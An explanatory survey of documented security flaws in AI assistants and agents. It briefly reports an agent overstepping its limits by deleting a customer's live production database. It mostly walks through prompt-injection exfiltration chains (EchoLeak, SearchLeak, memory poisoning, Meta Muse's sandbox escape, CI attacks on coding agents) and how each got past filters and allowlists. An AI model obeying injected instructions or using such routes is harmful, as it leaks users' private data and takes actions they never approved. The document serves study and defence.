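# Documented security and reliability flaws in deployed AI assistants and agents

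## What counts as a flaw in an AI assistant or agent?

An AI assistant is a program built on a large language model (LLM), a system that takes in text and generates more text. An agent is a program in which the language model also chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) gives typical cases, such as coding agents that run commands, assistants that manage someone's email, agents that complete forms on websites and agents that move money out of a digital wallet. These programs need access to private files and accounts to do such work, and they read a lot of text written by strangers. A flaw, in the broad sense, is any weakness in the model or the software around it that lets private data reach the wrong people or lets the program do damage its user never wanted.

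### One request through an agent

Suppose a person asks a mail assistant when the plumber's invoice is due. The program around the model first assembles a prompt from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a description of each available tool and the user's question. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the next steps in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a mail assistant can work the same way. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are numbers that stand for short pieces of text, and the model generates more tokens from them. These form either a final answer or a request for a tool call, in this case a search of the mailbox.

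The model cannot search a mailbox itself, so the surrounding program runs the search, adds the results to the prompt and queries the model again. On this second pass, the model may output a request for the full text of one email, which the program fetches and adds to the prompt. On the third pass, the model outputs the due date, and the loop ends. Bolin points out that in Codex the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, and that a single question can trigger hundreds of tool calls.

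Many assistants add a retrieval step. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the usual design. A retriever converts the query into a list of numbers, finds passages with similar numbers in an indexed collection and appends them to the model's context, which is all the text the model receives at one moment. By the end of the plumber example, the context holds words from the company that built the assistant, from the user, from the plumber and from anyone else whose message happened to match the search.

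Every model has a maximum context length. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, and the model loses whatever that version omits.

Each item in a Codex prompt also has a role label. Bolin lists four for the initial prompt, in decreasing order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant. One developer message describes the sandbox to the model. The sandbox itself is separate software that limits which files and network connections the agent's commands may use. It covers only the command tool that Codex provides. Tools that other parties provide through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to agents, must have their own safeguards.

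### No boundary between instructions and data

Web developers met a similar problem with databases long before language models. A website that looks up a customer sends its database a command containing the name the visitor typed. If the site pastes that text directly into the command, a visitor can type a further command and the database will run it. This is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language programs use to communicate with databases. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the site sends the command with an empty slot and sends the name separately. The database engine treats whatever arrives in the slot as a value, never as a command.

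In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that a language model has no internal distinction between instructions and data because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. In the article's example, a recruiter's system tells a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in their CV asking for approval. That sentence enters the same stream of text as the recruiter's instructions, and the model may act on it.

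Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. It is *indirect* when the attacker places the text in material that the model reads while working, such as a CV, an email or a web page.

Role labels are supposed to supply the missing boundary, and vendors train their models to respect them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) put identical passages of web text under different role labels and trained small classifiers on the models' internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When applied to other text, they identified each passage as the role whose style it imitated, even when it was labeled as a different role. A command in a web page that sounds like the user therefore produces internal activity much like that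 of a command from the user. In 1,000 attempts to make agents send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Training does have some effect. In another experiment by Ye and colleagues, ordinary commands hidden in a web page succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on every model but one. But that low rate was measured on one set of attacks, whereas a parameterised query gives a guarantee that also covers inputs nobody has thought of yet.

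David C therefore proposes to treat the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting what it can do once confused. David C also writes that prompt injection *may* never be fully preventable. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security organisation OWASP, who said the problem was still unsolved in June 2026. Fogel gave the same cause, a single sequence of tokens without reliable privilege boundaries, and added that the consequences have grown because an injection that once produced a bad answer can now set off a chain of actions.

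People often use "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. In a 2024 post, the software developer Simon Willison defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into a model. He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application, which requires that the application join trusted text from its developer with untrusted text from another source. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces both definitions. A jailbreaker is a user trying to get around the rules, for example to obtain an answer that the vendor wants the model to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is normally the victim and may have done no more than ask for a summary. The categories overlap, since some jailbreaks work by imitating the developer's system prompt.

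### Hijackings, leaks and mistakes

Prompt injection is one of a family of flaws that let an attacker hijack an assistant, making it serve someone other than its user. A well-known case is EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email.

A second family of flaws is leaks through ordinary software faults. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems have the same kinds of flaws as any other software, in addition to AI-specific ones. If a server shows one customer another customer's conversation, nobody has deceived the model, and a better model would not prevent the leak. The frameworks that developers use to build AI applications have conventional weaknesses too. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws across 11 frameworks, and each flaw allowed an attacker to run code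 on someone else's machine.

The third family is non-adversarial incidents, which are harmful mistakes that involve no attacker. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live production database.

Not everyone would call all of this a security matter. Pustozerova and colleagues separate security, which protects an AI system from malicious outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system. By that definition, the Replit deletion is a safety incident. Wang and colleagues count an event as an agent incident if the agent took an action through a tool and the action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. This includes the deletion, but their tests leave out harm that came from a vendor's own infrastructure. Both definitions suit their research, but each omits something that a user could reasonably call a flaw.

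Different types of flaw can also combine. An injected instruction does more damage when it reaches a tool that runs commands without checking them, and that missing check is a conventional software flaw.

### The same input, different results

A conventional bug is usually repeatable. Given the same input and starting conditions, the program fails in the same way, and a developer can confirm a repair by trying the input again. Agent failures are less repeatable. Wang and colleagues note that an agent incident, unlike the result of a software exploit, depends on a model's choice, which can change from run to run.

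The variation comes largely from sampling. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Operators can set the randomness to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token. Even then, commercial services do not return the same output every time, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. In an agent, a small early difference can lead to a different tool call and then a different outcome.

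Benchmarks that repeat each task measure how inconsistent agents are. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer as a person would. In ten runs of each task, an agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. The newer *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests agents on everyday office work. Its best agent, Astra 6.2 max, solved 84.0% of tasks at least once in three runs and 50.0% all three times. It succeeded in only some runs on 32 tasks, and on 16 of those it did something in a failing run that the task required it not to do, so an inconsistent agent can cause harm as well as leave work unfinished.

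These figures concern ordinary work without an attacker, but a model's response to an injected instruction is sampled in the same way, which favours an attacker who can keep trying. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. An attack that works one time in a hundred therefore has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. Sampling also means that one failed retry is weak evidence that a repair worked, since an attack that succeeded half the time before the repair would have failed a single retry half the time anyway.

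### The vocabulary of disclosure

An invented case can introduce most of the standard terms that security researchers and vendors use for flaws. Suppose a company sells a mail assistant, Fernpost, as both a desktop program and a website. A researcher finds that certain incoming messages cause Fernpost to copy entries from the user's address book into its reply. This is a *vulnerability*, a weakness that an attacker could exploit. She uses two of her own mailboxes to prepare a *proof of concept*, a demonstration that the flaw can be exploited. Sending the addresses to someone with no right to them is *exfiltration*.

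She reports the flaw privately and agrees to publish only after a fix or 90 days, whichever comes first. This is *coordinated disclosure*, which older texts often call responsible disclosure. The company pays her a *bug bounty*, which IBM's *What is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures)?* describes as a reward for finding and responsibly reporting vulnerabilities.

The flaw also receives a *CVE* identifier, a public reference number for one vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, authorised organisations assign these numbers, ideally when the flaw is first publicly disclosed, so that people discussing it can be sure they mean the same one. A separate *CVSS score*, from 0 to 10, rates severity, and Fernpost's flaw gets 7.5. Finally, the company publishes an *advisory*, a notice naming the vulnerability, the affected versions and the fix.

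Desktop customers have to install the new version. The company repairs the website on its own computers. This *server-side fix* reaches every user at once, and outsiders cannot inspect it.

The CVE system developed around products like the desktop program. NIST (2022), the US standards institute, describes its primary purpose as identifying vulnerabilities and tying them to specific versions of code, and says that mitigation typically involves changing code. The system fits less well if Fernpost's website leaked because its model followed instructions in a stranger's email, and the company responded by retraining the model or rewording the system prompt. Customers then have no version number to check. The researcher can resend her test message, but a single harmless reply wouldn't show that the flaw is fixed, because it may be luck.

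### From a private report to indirect injection

Prompt injection was first disclosed privately. Preamble (2022), an AI security company, records in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* that it reported the weakness to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and that OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble published its report on 22 September, when the weakness was already public. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits Jon Cefalu with the May report and Riley Goodside with the first public release, in September. Goodside showed that GPT-3, when asked to translate a sentence, would instead follow an instruction inside it, even after a warning that the text might contain such tricks.

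Willison responded a day later in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) and popularised the name, choosing it for the parallel with SQL injection. A Twitter user had used the same phrase in May. Willison hoped that models might one day accept instructions and data separately, as databases do. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison admitted having no reliable solution. In April 2023, Willison added to the first post that separating the inputs looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

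In the first examples, the attacker typed directly into the program. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which the user is innocent and the attacker's instructions arrive in content the model retrieves. They built mock applications that could search the web, read and send email, consult an address book and store notes. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. For safety, the mock tools returned only prepared content, and most of the Bing tests used pages on the researchers' own computer.

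Retrieved instructions steered the models. In Bing Chat, they usually kept their effect for the rest of the conversation, and the service blocked some requests when a user typed them but not when they came from a web page. In the mock mail program, one message caused the assistant to forward the injected text to the user's contacts, where other assistants might read it. An injection saved in the assistant's notes took effect again in a later session. Results with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, were weaker and depended heavily on the surrounding code. Greshake and colleagues showed that such attacks were possible but did not measure how often they would succeed.

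## How can an email or a web page make an assistant hand over private data?

Greshake and colleagues ran most of their attacks on mock applications. Two years later, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, achieved the same kind of hijacking in a product that businesses were using, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It drafts messages, summarises documents and answers questions from the user's own mail and files. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and its public identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

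Reddy and Gujral, who base their analysis on Aim Labs' report, describe an attacker who has no account at the victim's company and cannot ask Copilot anything. The attacker can only send an employee an email that contains no malware and wait for the employee to use Copilot as usual.

### How the email entered the context

An email can affect a model only after the surrounding program puts it into the context. Microsoft had placed a classifier in front of Copilot's model to catch messages containing injected instructions. Aim Labs got past it by wording the instructions as a request to the human recipient and never mentioning Copilot or AI. Many office emails ask people to gather documents and pass them on, so a filter strict enough to stop such a message would probably also stop a lot of legitimate mail.

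Copilot also had to retrieve the email when it searched for passages matching the user's question. Aim Labs, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, filled the email with passages on subjects that employees often ask about, such as onboarding new staff and leave of absence, and put the instructions next to each one. If an employee then asked about leave, Copilot would probably retrieve part of the attacker's email along with the company's own documents.

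The stranger's text and the company's private text were then in the same context, and the injected instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive item in it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the attack could take any data in that context, which might include earlier messages in the conversation as well as retrieved files. Copilot can retrieve anything its user has permission to read, so the data at risk depended on the employee's access and on what Copilot had retrieved for the question.

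### How the data left without a click

Copilot could not send an email on its own, but the chat window displayed its answers with working links and images. If the web address in a link or image points to the attacker's server and has a secret added to the end, any request for that address sends the secret to the attacker's logs.

Microsoft had anticipated this and made Copilot remove links to outside sites from its answers before the user saw them. However, the filter recognised only the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, the simple notation that chat programs use for formatting, and missed a second, less common way. If the attack had relied on this gap alone, the employee would still have had to click the link.

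An image needs no click, because the chat window fetches it automatically to display it. The same gap in the filter let an image address through. The last barrier was the content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load material. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams domain was, and a service on that domain would forward a request to any address named in it. The browser therefore sent the secret to the Teams service, which relayed it to the attacker.

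The email also included an instruction to the reader never to refer to it, so Copilot left the email out of the sources for its answer. The employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Security researchers call an attack like this "zero-click". The term can be slightly misleading, since the employee still had to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email. But asking questions is a normal use of Copilot, and caution about suspicious links would not have prevented the attack.

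### From the report in January to publication in June

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft partly fixed it in April and completed a server-side fix in May. Microsoft published an advisory on 11 June, and Aim Labs published its account the same day. The flaw remained at least partly open for about four months after the report, and customers could not patch the product themselves.

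TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft described the problem as "AI command injection" and that it received a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10. Customers did not have to do anything.

Microsoft said that no bad actors had accessed user data through the flaw, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. There is no evidence against that statement, but outsiders have little means of checking it because the relay ran on Microsoft's servers and a victim would have noticed almost nothing.

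Reddy and Gujral seem to claim too much when they call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing "concrete data exfiltration" from a production system. The exfiltration was a researcher's demonstration, and researchers had demonstrated similar leaks in other products since 2023. Aim Labs made the narrower claim that EchoLeak was the first zero-click AI vulnerability discovered. It also coined the term "LLM scope violation" for the underlying fault, in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use privileged data elsewhere in its context. Willison saw no need for the term because the pattern was already familiar.

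### The lethal trifecta

Five days after the disclosure, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave a general description of that pattern. An attacker can steal data through an agent that combines three capabilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate outward.

EchoLeak had all three. The private data was the employee's mail and files, the untrusted content was a stranger's email, and the data could leave through an image that the chat window loaded automatically. Willison lists fourteen earlier cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q, Slack and xAI's Grok.

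Removing any one of these capabilities prevents the theft. A mail assistant has to read the user's mail, including mail from strangers, to be useful, so developers usually try to remove its ability to send data out. Willison writes that vendors fixed almost all of the earlier cases promptly, mostly by that method. An injected instruction may still corrupt the assistant's answer, but the private data doesn't leak.

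The instructions can also come from a web page. Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* describes a flaw in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in assistant. When a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request, so text on the page could direct the assistant to the user's email in another tab. This case has the same three parts: an untrusted page, private email, and a browser that can contact almost any site on the web. Brave makes a competing browser, which is a reason to read its general warnings with some care.

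The hard part of stopping an assistant from sending data out is finding every route the data could take. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes several products whose developers had restricted outward communication but missed a route. Four of these cases show how varied the oversights are.

| Product and date of the report | Untrusted content | Private data | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
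| Notion 3.0, September 2025 | Hidden text in a PDF | A company's client list | A search tool that also accepted web addresses |
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | A web form for sales enquiries | Email addresses of potential customers | An image on an expired domain that was still on the approved list |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | An injection in material the agent read | Download links for the user's files | Images in emails that the agent sent to its own user |
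| Claude chat, July 2026 | A web page posing as an identity check | The user's name, home city and employer | A series of links that together spelled out the data |

In the Salesforce case, the researchers registered the expired domain and received the data. In the Claude case, Anthropic let Claude visit addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, but not addresses that Claude built itself, so an attacker could not tell it to put a secret in a new address. However, Claude could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. The security researcher Ayush Paul made a site on which each link stood for a letter, and Claude revealed the user's details through the links it followed. Anthropic has since removed Claude's ability to follow those links.

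The trifecta is a reliable list of what an attacker needs to steal data through an agent, but it doesn't show how often a particular attack will work. Willison has sometimes written as if the three capabilities together guarantee a leak, but more recent evidence suggests they don't. In August 2026 Anthropic published results from Trajectory Labs, a company it had commissioned to attack its coding agent, Claude Code. None of 720 attempts across 72 injection scenarios succeeded against three recent Claude models in "auto mode", in which software rather than the user decides whether to approve each action. Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation, and he described a type of attack using a malicious software package that he did not see how auto mode could stop.

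### SearchLeak: a similar leak a year later

On 15 June 2026, a year after the EchoLeak disclosure, the security company Varonis published *SearchLeak* (2026), which describes another way to take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The flaw is in Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's emails, meetings and files. Microsoft assigned it CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and rated it critical on its own scale, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*.

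This attack began with a link to Copilot's search page, which, like many search pages, ran any query included in the web address. But Copilot's page passed the query to a language model, which treated the words as instructions as well as search terms. An attacker could therefore put a request in a link to a genuine Microsoft site and send the link by any channel. When the victim clicked it, Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and placed what it found in the address of an image.

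Microsoft's software tried to block images in answers by wrapping the finished answer in a code block, so that the browser would show any image instruction as plain text. But it added the code block only after the model had stopped writing, while the browser displayed the answer piece by piece as it arrived. The browser had therefore already requested the image before the code block was in place. Programmers call this a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first.

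The content security policy would still have blocked a request to the attacker's server. But it allowed requests to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, whose image search fetches pictures from addresses that people submit. Bing fetched an address that pointed to the attacker's server and contained the stolen text.

The last stage closely repeats EchoLeak. Both attacks put the data in the address of an image, and a Microsoft service on the approved list relayed it to a server that was not on the list. EchoLeak used Teams in 2025 and the later attack used Bing in 2026, so whatever Microsoft changed after EchoLeak, the list still included a service that would forward a request. Both attacks also used the victim's permissions, so the attacker never had to log in.

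EchoLeak and SearchLeak had different entry points and different ways past the output filter. EchoLeak used a notation that the filter did not recognise, while SearchLeak exploited the filter's timing. Varonis points out that neither the timing fault nor the relay is a new type of bug. It regards only SearchLeak's entry point, which it calls "parameter-to-prompt injection", as specific to AI. Varonis had already found the same weakness in the consumer version of Copilot, as Taler (2026) describes in *Reprompt*. It was surprised that the weakness also worked in the enterprise version, which has additional protections.

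SearchLeak also fits the trifecta, but the attacker's words arrived as the user's own request, whereas in EchoLeak they came in a retrieved document, where a developer might at least label them as suspect. A filter on incoming mail would miss the SearchLeak attack, and training a model to trust its user over its documents would, if anything, have made the attack easier.

SearchLeak was somewhat harder to carry out than EchoLeak because the user had to click a link. But the link led to a real Microsoft domain, and Varonis says ordinary anti-phishing tools would not have blocked it. The worked example takes the subject line of one email, which can be serious by itself because subject lines sometimes contain sign-in codes. Varonis also lists other data at risk, including salaries and acquisition plans, based on what the search can reach. Microsoft has patched the flaw. Varonis does not say whether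 anyone used it before then.

### Meta Muse: an agent built to withstand attack

Microsoft added protections to Copilot one by one. Meta took a more systematic approach with Muse, a personal agent launched on 8 September 2026. Muse uses the accounts a user connects, browses the web and can make purchases. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026), Tarek Sheasha, an engineer and vice-president at Meta, wrote that any such agent would make mistakes and sometimes come under attack through the data it reads. Meta therefore "designed the system to assume the agent may be under attack" and tried to limit the damage.

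Each user's Muse has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's data centre. The agent runs in a container, a closed-off part of that machine, and the passwords and access tokens for the user's accounts are stored outside it. A separate program called Sentinel also runs outside the container, where it inspects outgoing traffic and can ask the user for approval. Meta (2026) promised at launch that nothing Muse did would reach the internet unless Sentinel approved it. Muse needs private data and untrusted content to be useful, so the design concentrates on controlling outgoing traffic. Meta was confident enough to offer up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection affecting a single user.

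On 20 November the security firm NebuSec published an attack that got past most of these defences. It required only that the agent open a malicious web page and export it as a document. Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta Muse*, sets out the stages:

1. Muse used the Chromium browser to make PDFs from web pages. A flaw in the browser let the page run code inside the agent's container during the export.
2. Sentinel misclassified certain outgoing requests, so the code could send the user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server without any request for approval. The researchers could also alter both.
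3. A flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, let the researchers break out of the container and take full control of the user's virtual machine.

Full control gave access to the credential store, the saved files and Sentinel itself. According to Antipov (2026), in *ИИ больше нельзя верить*, NebuSec used its own automated tool to develop the kernel attacks, and the attacks succeeded in more than 99.9% of its tests.

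The researchers did not get from the virtual machine to the server underneath it or to any other customer's machine. Meta's outermost barrier therefore held and would have limited the damage to one person, but an attacker could have stolen that person's keys to every account connected to Muse.

The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports NebuSec's remark that each of Muse's controls worked as designed. That is hard to reconcile with the second stage, in which Sentinel let through traffic it was meant to block. Cornelißen's more useful explanation is that the researchers defeated the layers one at a time, and no layer made up for the failure of the one before. Sentinel ran on the same virtual machine as the agent it was guarding, so anyone who took over the machine also controlled Sentinel. A control on separate hardware would have been harder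 to reach.

All three parts of the trifecta were present once Sentinel had failed. Willison's account concerns instructions that a model follows, but this malicious page attacked the browser, so even a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would have leaked the same data. An assistant that opens strangers' files needs the same security updates as any other program that opens them.

NebuSec's work was a laboratory demonstration. The firm says it reported the flaws to the Muse team, which fixed all of them before publication. Meta had not publicly confirmed the fixes when The Hacker News and Cornelißen wrote about them on 21 and 22 November. Cornelißen reports that, according to NebuSec, the attack affected no real users, but The Hacker News notes that the firm's write-up leaves open whether anyone accessed user data before the fixes. Only Meta is in a position to check for earlier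 intrusions.

### Injections that stay in memory

NebuSec's ability to alter Muse's memories matters because those memories outlast the conversation. Many assistants save notes about their users, for example that someone is vegetarian or works in accounting, and add those notes to the context of later conversations. In an attack called memory poisoning, an injection makes the assistant save a note containing the attacker's words, which then return every time the assistant loads that note, even long after the user has closed the original page. Greshake and colleagues did this to a mock assistant in 2023, and a researcher demonstrated it in ChatGPT in 2024.

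*Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (Schneier, 2024) describes a researcher who first showed that outside content could plant false memories in ChatGPT's long-term memory. A month later, he sent OpenAI a second report with a proof of concept for the ChatGPT app on macOS. A user only had to ask ChatGPT to view a web link that led to a malicious image. From then on, the app sent a copy of everything the user typed and everything ChatGPT answered to the researcher's server.

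The case meets Willison's three conditions, but at different times. The untrusted content arrived once, in the first conversation. The private data was whatever the user typed afterwards, much of which did not exist when the attack took place, and each later exchange produced its own outgoing message. EchoLeak, by contrast, could take only what was in the context when the employee asked a question. This attack would have continued even if the user had become suspicious of the web page and started a new conversation, which would have stopped an ordinary injection.

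Attackers can also target an assistant's memory for the private data it holds. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* reports that ChatGPT placed information from past chats in the system prompt. If the user asked ChatGPT to analyse a document, malicious instructions in that document could make it send this information to an attacker through a gap in OpenAI's check for safe web addresses. Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes seven further vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, some of which still worked with GPT-5. They included ways to steal data from memories and chat history and to make an injection persist.

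It is less clear how often memory poisoning succeeds in everyday use. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports on a research attack, MINJA, in which the attacker plants false records just by sending an agent ordinary-looking queries. More than 95% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and more than 70% of attacks then had the intended effect. The tests used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, which are now old models. A later study of agents that handle medical records noted that the test conditions had been ideal for the attacker, and that little was still known about how well the attack works in realistic settings.

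Poisoned memory can do harm even when no data leaves. TechRadar gives a hypothetical example from the security company Forcepoint, in which an assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Hidden text on the page says that a certain company is the official provider for emergency bookings, and the assistant saves this as a fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends that company. An agent with no outward connection could give the same bad advice. The trifecta describes the conditions for stealing data, so it does not cover this kind of manipulation.

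Forcepoint proposes that assistants record where each memory came from and ask the user to confirm any new memory that contradicts an existing one. Without such records, neither the model nor a user reading through the list can easily tell a false memory from a true one. TechRadar still recommends checking the memory settings from time to time, but concedes that many people never will.

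## How are an agent's tools, permissions and add-ons turned against its user?

An agent acts with its user's authority. A coding agent running under a programmer's account can usually read the same files, change the same projects and use the same stored passwords as the programmer. If the model follows an injected instruction, the attacker can use all of this access.

Developers cannot rely on the model to refuse every such instruction, so they also put checks in the software around it, called the *harness*. These checks determine which actions need the user's approval, which websites the agent may contact and which files it will accept as settings. They fail when they accept something an attacker can control, such as a settings file that came with a stranger's code.

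### Agents that read public bug reports

Elad Meged of Novee Security presented a series of such failures in August 2026 at Black Hat USA, a security conference. He had attacked three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex.

All three can work unsupervised in *continuous integration* (CI), in which a server automatically processes changes and messages in a software project. On GitHub, which hosts many projects' code, anyone with an account can usually open an *issue*, a public message that reports a bug or asks for a feature. A project's owners can have an agent read each new issue and label it or draft a fix. The server, called a runner, often holds access tokens that permit changes to the project. The agent then reads strangers' text on a machine that holds these tokens, and nobody approves its actions.

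Meged tested each agent with default settings on its vendor's own repository, the store of a project's code and history. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, points out that the vendors therefore could not blame a customer for configuring the agent badly. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, adds that other organisations with similar defaults could have the same weaknesses.

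Other researchers used text on GitHub to reach secrets in a related set of attacks called "Comment and Control". In June, Microsoft (2026) reported that Claude Code's GitHub Action, the version that runs in CI, could expose secrets when it processed untrusted issues.

### Claude Code: three repairs in about three months

Anthropic had already warned in its documentation for the GitHub Action that attackers could get past its filter on incoming text, according to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, an attendee's notes on the talk. The later checks therefore had to stop any attack that the filter missed. Because no person was available to approve each step, Anthropic had approved some tools in advance, including a few commands for git, the program that records changes to code. A series of 23 checks examined each command for signs of a second command hidden inside it.

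Meged found that one permitted git command had an option whose value git treats as the name of a program to run, while the checks treated it as harmless text. An issue from a stranger could therefore make the agent run the stranger's code and reveal every secret in the workflow. Differences in how two pieces of software interpret the same text are a common cause of flaws in conventional programs too. Anthropic responded by removing most of the agent's command-line access.

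The second repair concerned two lists of commands in Claude Code. The first had more than 40 commands that only read files, which Claude Code ran without asking. The second, shorter list confined reading commands to the project folder. Any command on the first list but not the second could read files anywhere on the runner, including where the secrets were stored.

Anthropic first replied that this was outside its threat model, the set of attacks it designs against, and that it had never intended the restriction as a security barrier. It said it would be more interested in a way to get data out. Meged then found one in a reporting feature that copied the results of tool calls to the workflow's summary page. Anthropic closed that route, but the notes record no change to the file reading itself at this stage.

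The third repair addressed the remaining problem, which was another way for data to get out. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages normally asks permission before contacting a new site, but Anthropic had exempted about 98 sites so that the agent could look up documentation freely. One was Hugging Face, where anyone can open an account and publish AI models. The flaw's CVE record, MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), explains that the exemption covered every page on the domain, including pages an attacker had made, and that it also overrode the user's own restrictions on tools.

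The agent could not upload a stolen file to Hugging Face through this tool. But Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads and displays the totals publicly. A hijacked agent could spell out a secret by choosing which of the attacker's files to fetch, and the attacker could read it from the counters. The July 2026 attack on Claude's chat program worked in much the same way, with Claude following a series of links that stood for letters.

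This flaw is CVE-2026-54316, and MITRE classes the main error as a "permissive list of allowed inputs". The domain had a reputable owner, but outsiders could still use it to get data out, as with the Teams and Bing services on Microsoft 365 Copilot's approved list.

The flaw affected Claude Code from version 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163. Anthropic's advisory, which GitLab reproduces, said that users with automatic updates already had the fix. But some other products include their own copy of Claude Code. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* notes that its OpenShift Dev Spaces product shipped with an affected version, 2.1.138, and lists no workaround that meets Red Hat's standards.

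Scorers disagree about how serious the flaw was. *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists both a "medium" and a "critical" rating. The medium rating uses version 4 of the CVSS scale and the critical rating uses version 3, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the scorers also made different assumptions.

| Scorer | Score (CVSS version) | Difficulty of attack | Does a user have to do anything? | Can the attacker alter data? |
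|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's advisory | 6.0 (4.0) | Low, with preconditions | Only ordinary use | No |
| US National Vulnerability Database | 9.1 (3.1) | Low | No | Yes, seriously |
| Red Hat (preliminary) | 5.3 (3.1) | High | Yes | No |

The database's answer in the last column is hard to reconcile with the CVE record, which describes only the theft of data. A stolen access token might let an attacker change a project's code, but that would be a second step. Red Hat's "high" difficulty rating fits a programmer using Claude Code at a desk better than it fits CI. The attacker has to get untrusted text into the agent's context, and an agent that reads every new issue will load that text itself.

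All three repairs stopped the attack that Meged had shown. The second was an *incomplete fix*, a repair that leaves the same weakness reachable another way, because the agent could still read the secrets and needed only another way to send them out. Witts reports that Anthropic has since added further security features and that the vendors have patched all the vulnerabilities. But the first flaw has neither a CVE nor a published version number for its fix, according to the Korean news report *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명* (송, 2026). Customers therefore have no CVE or version number to check an old installation against.

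### Gemini CLI: automatic trust in a stranger's folder

Google's flaw, CVE-2026-12537, was more severe, and one form of it did not involve the model. Gemini CLI can load settings from the folder of the project it is working on. When a person was using it, the program first asked whether to trust the folder. In *headless* mode, where no person is present, it trusted every folder automatically, according to a Google advisory reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026).

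That default is dangerous if the agent reviews *pull requests*, which are changes that outsiders propose to a project, because these can include a settings file. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) traces the fault to the part of Gemini CLI that starts the sandbox. This part used text from the settings file in an operating-system command without first making it safe, so the attacker's code ran on the host machine before the sandbox had started. The flaw, a command injection, received a CVSS score of 10.0, the maximum.

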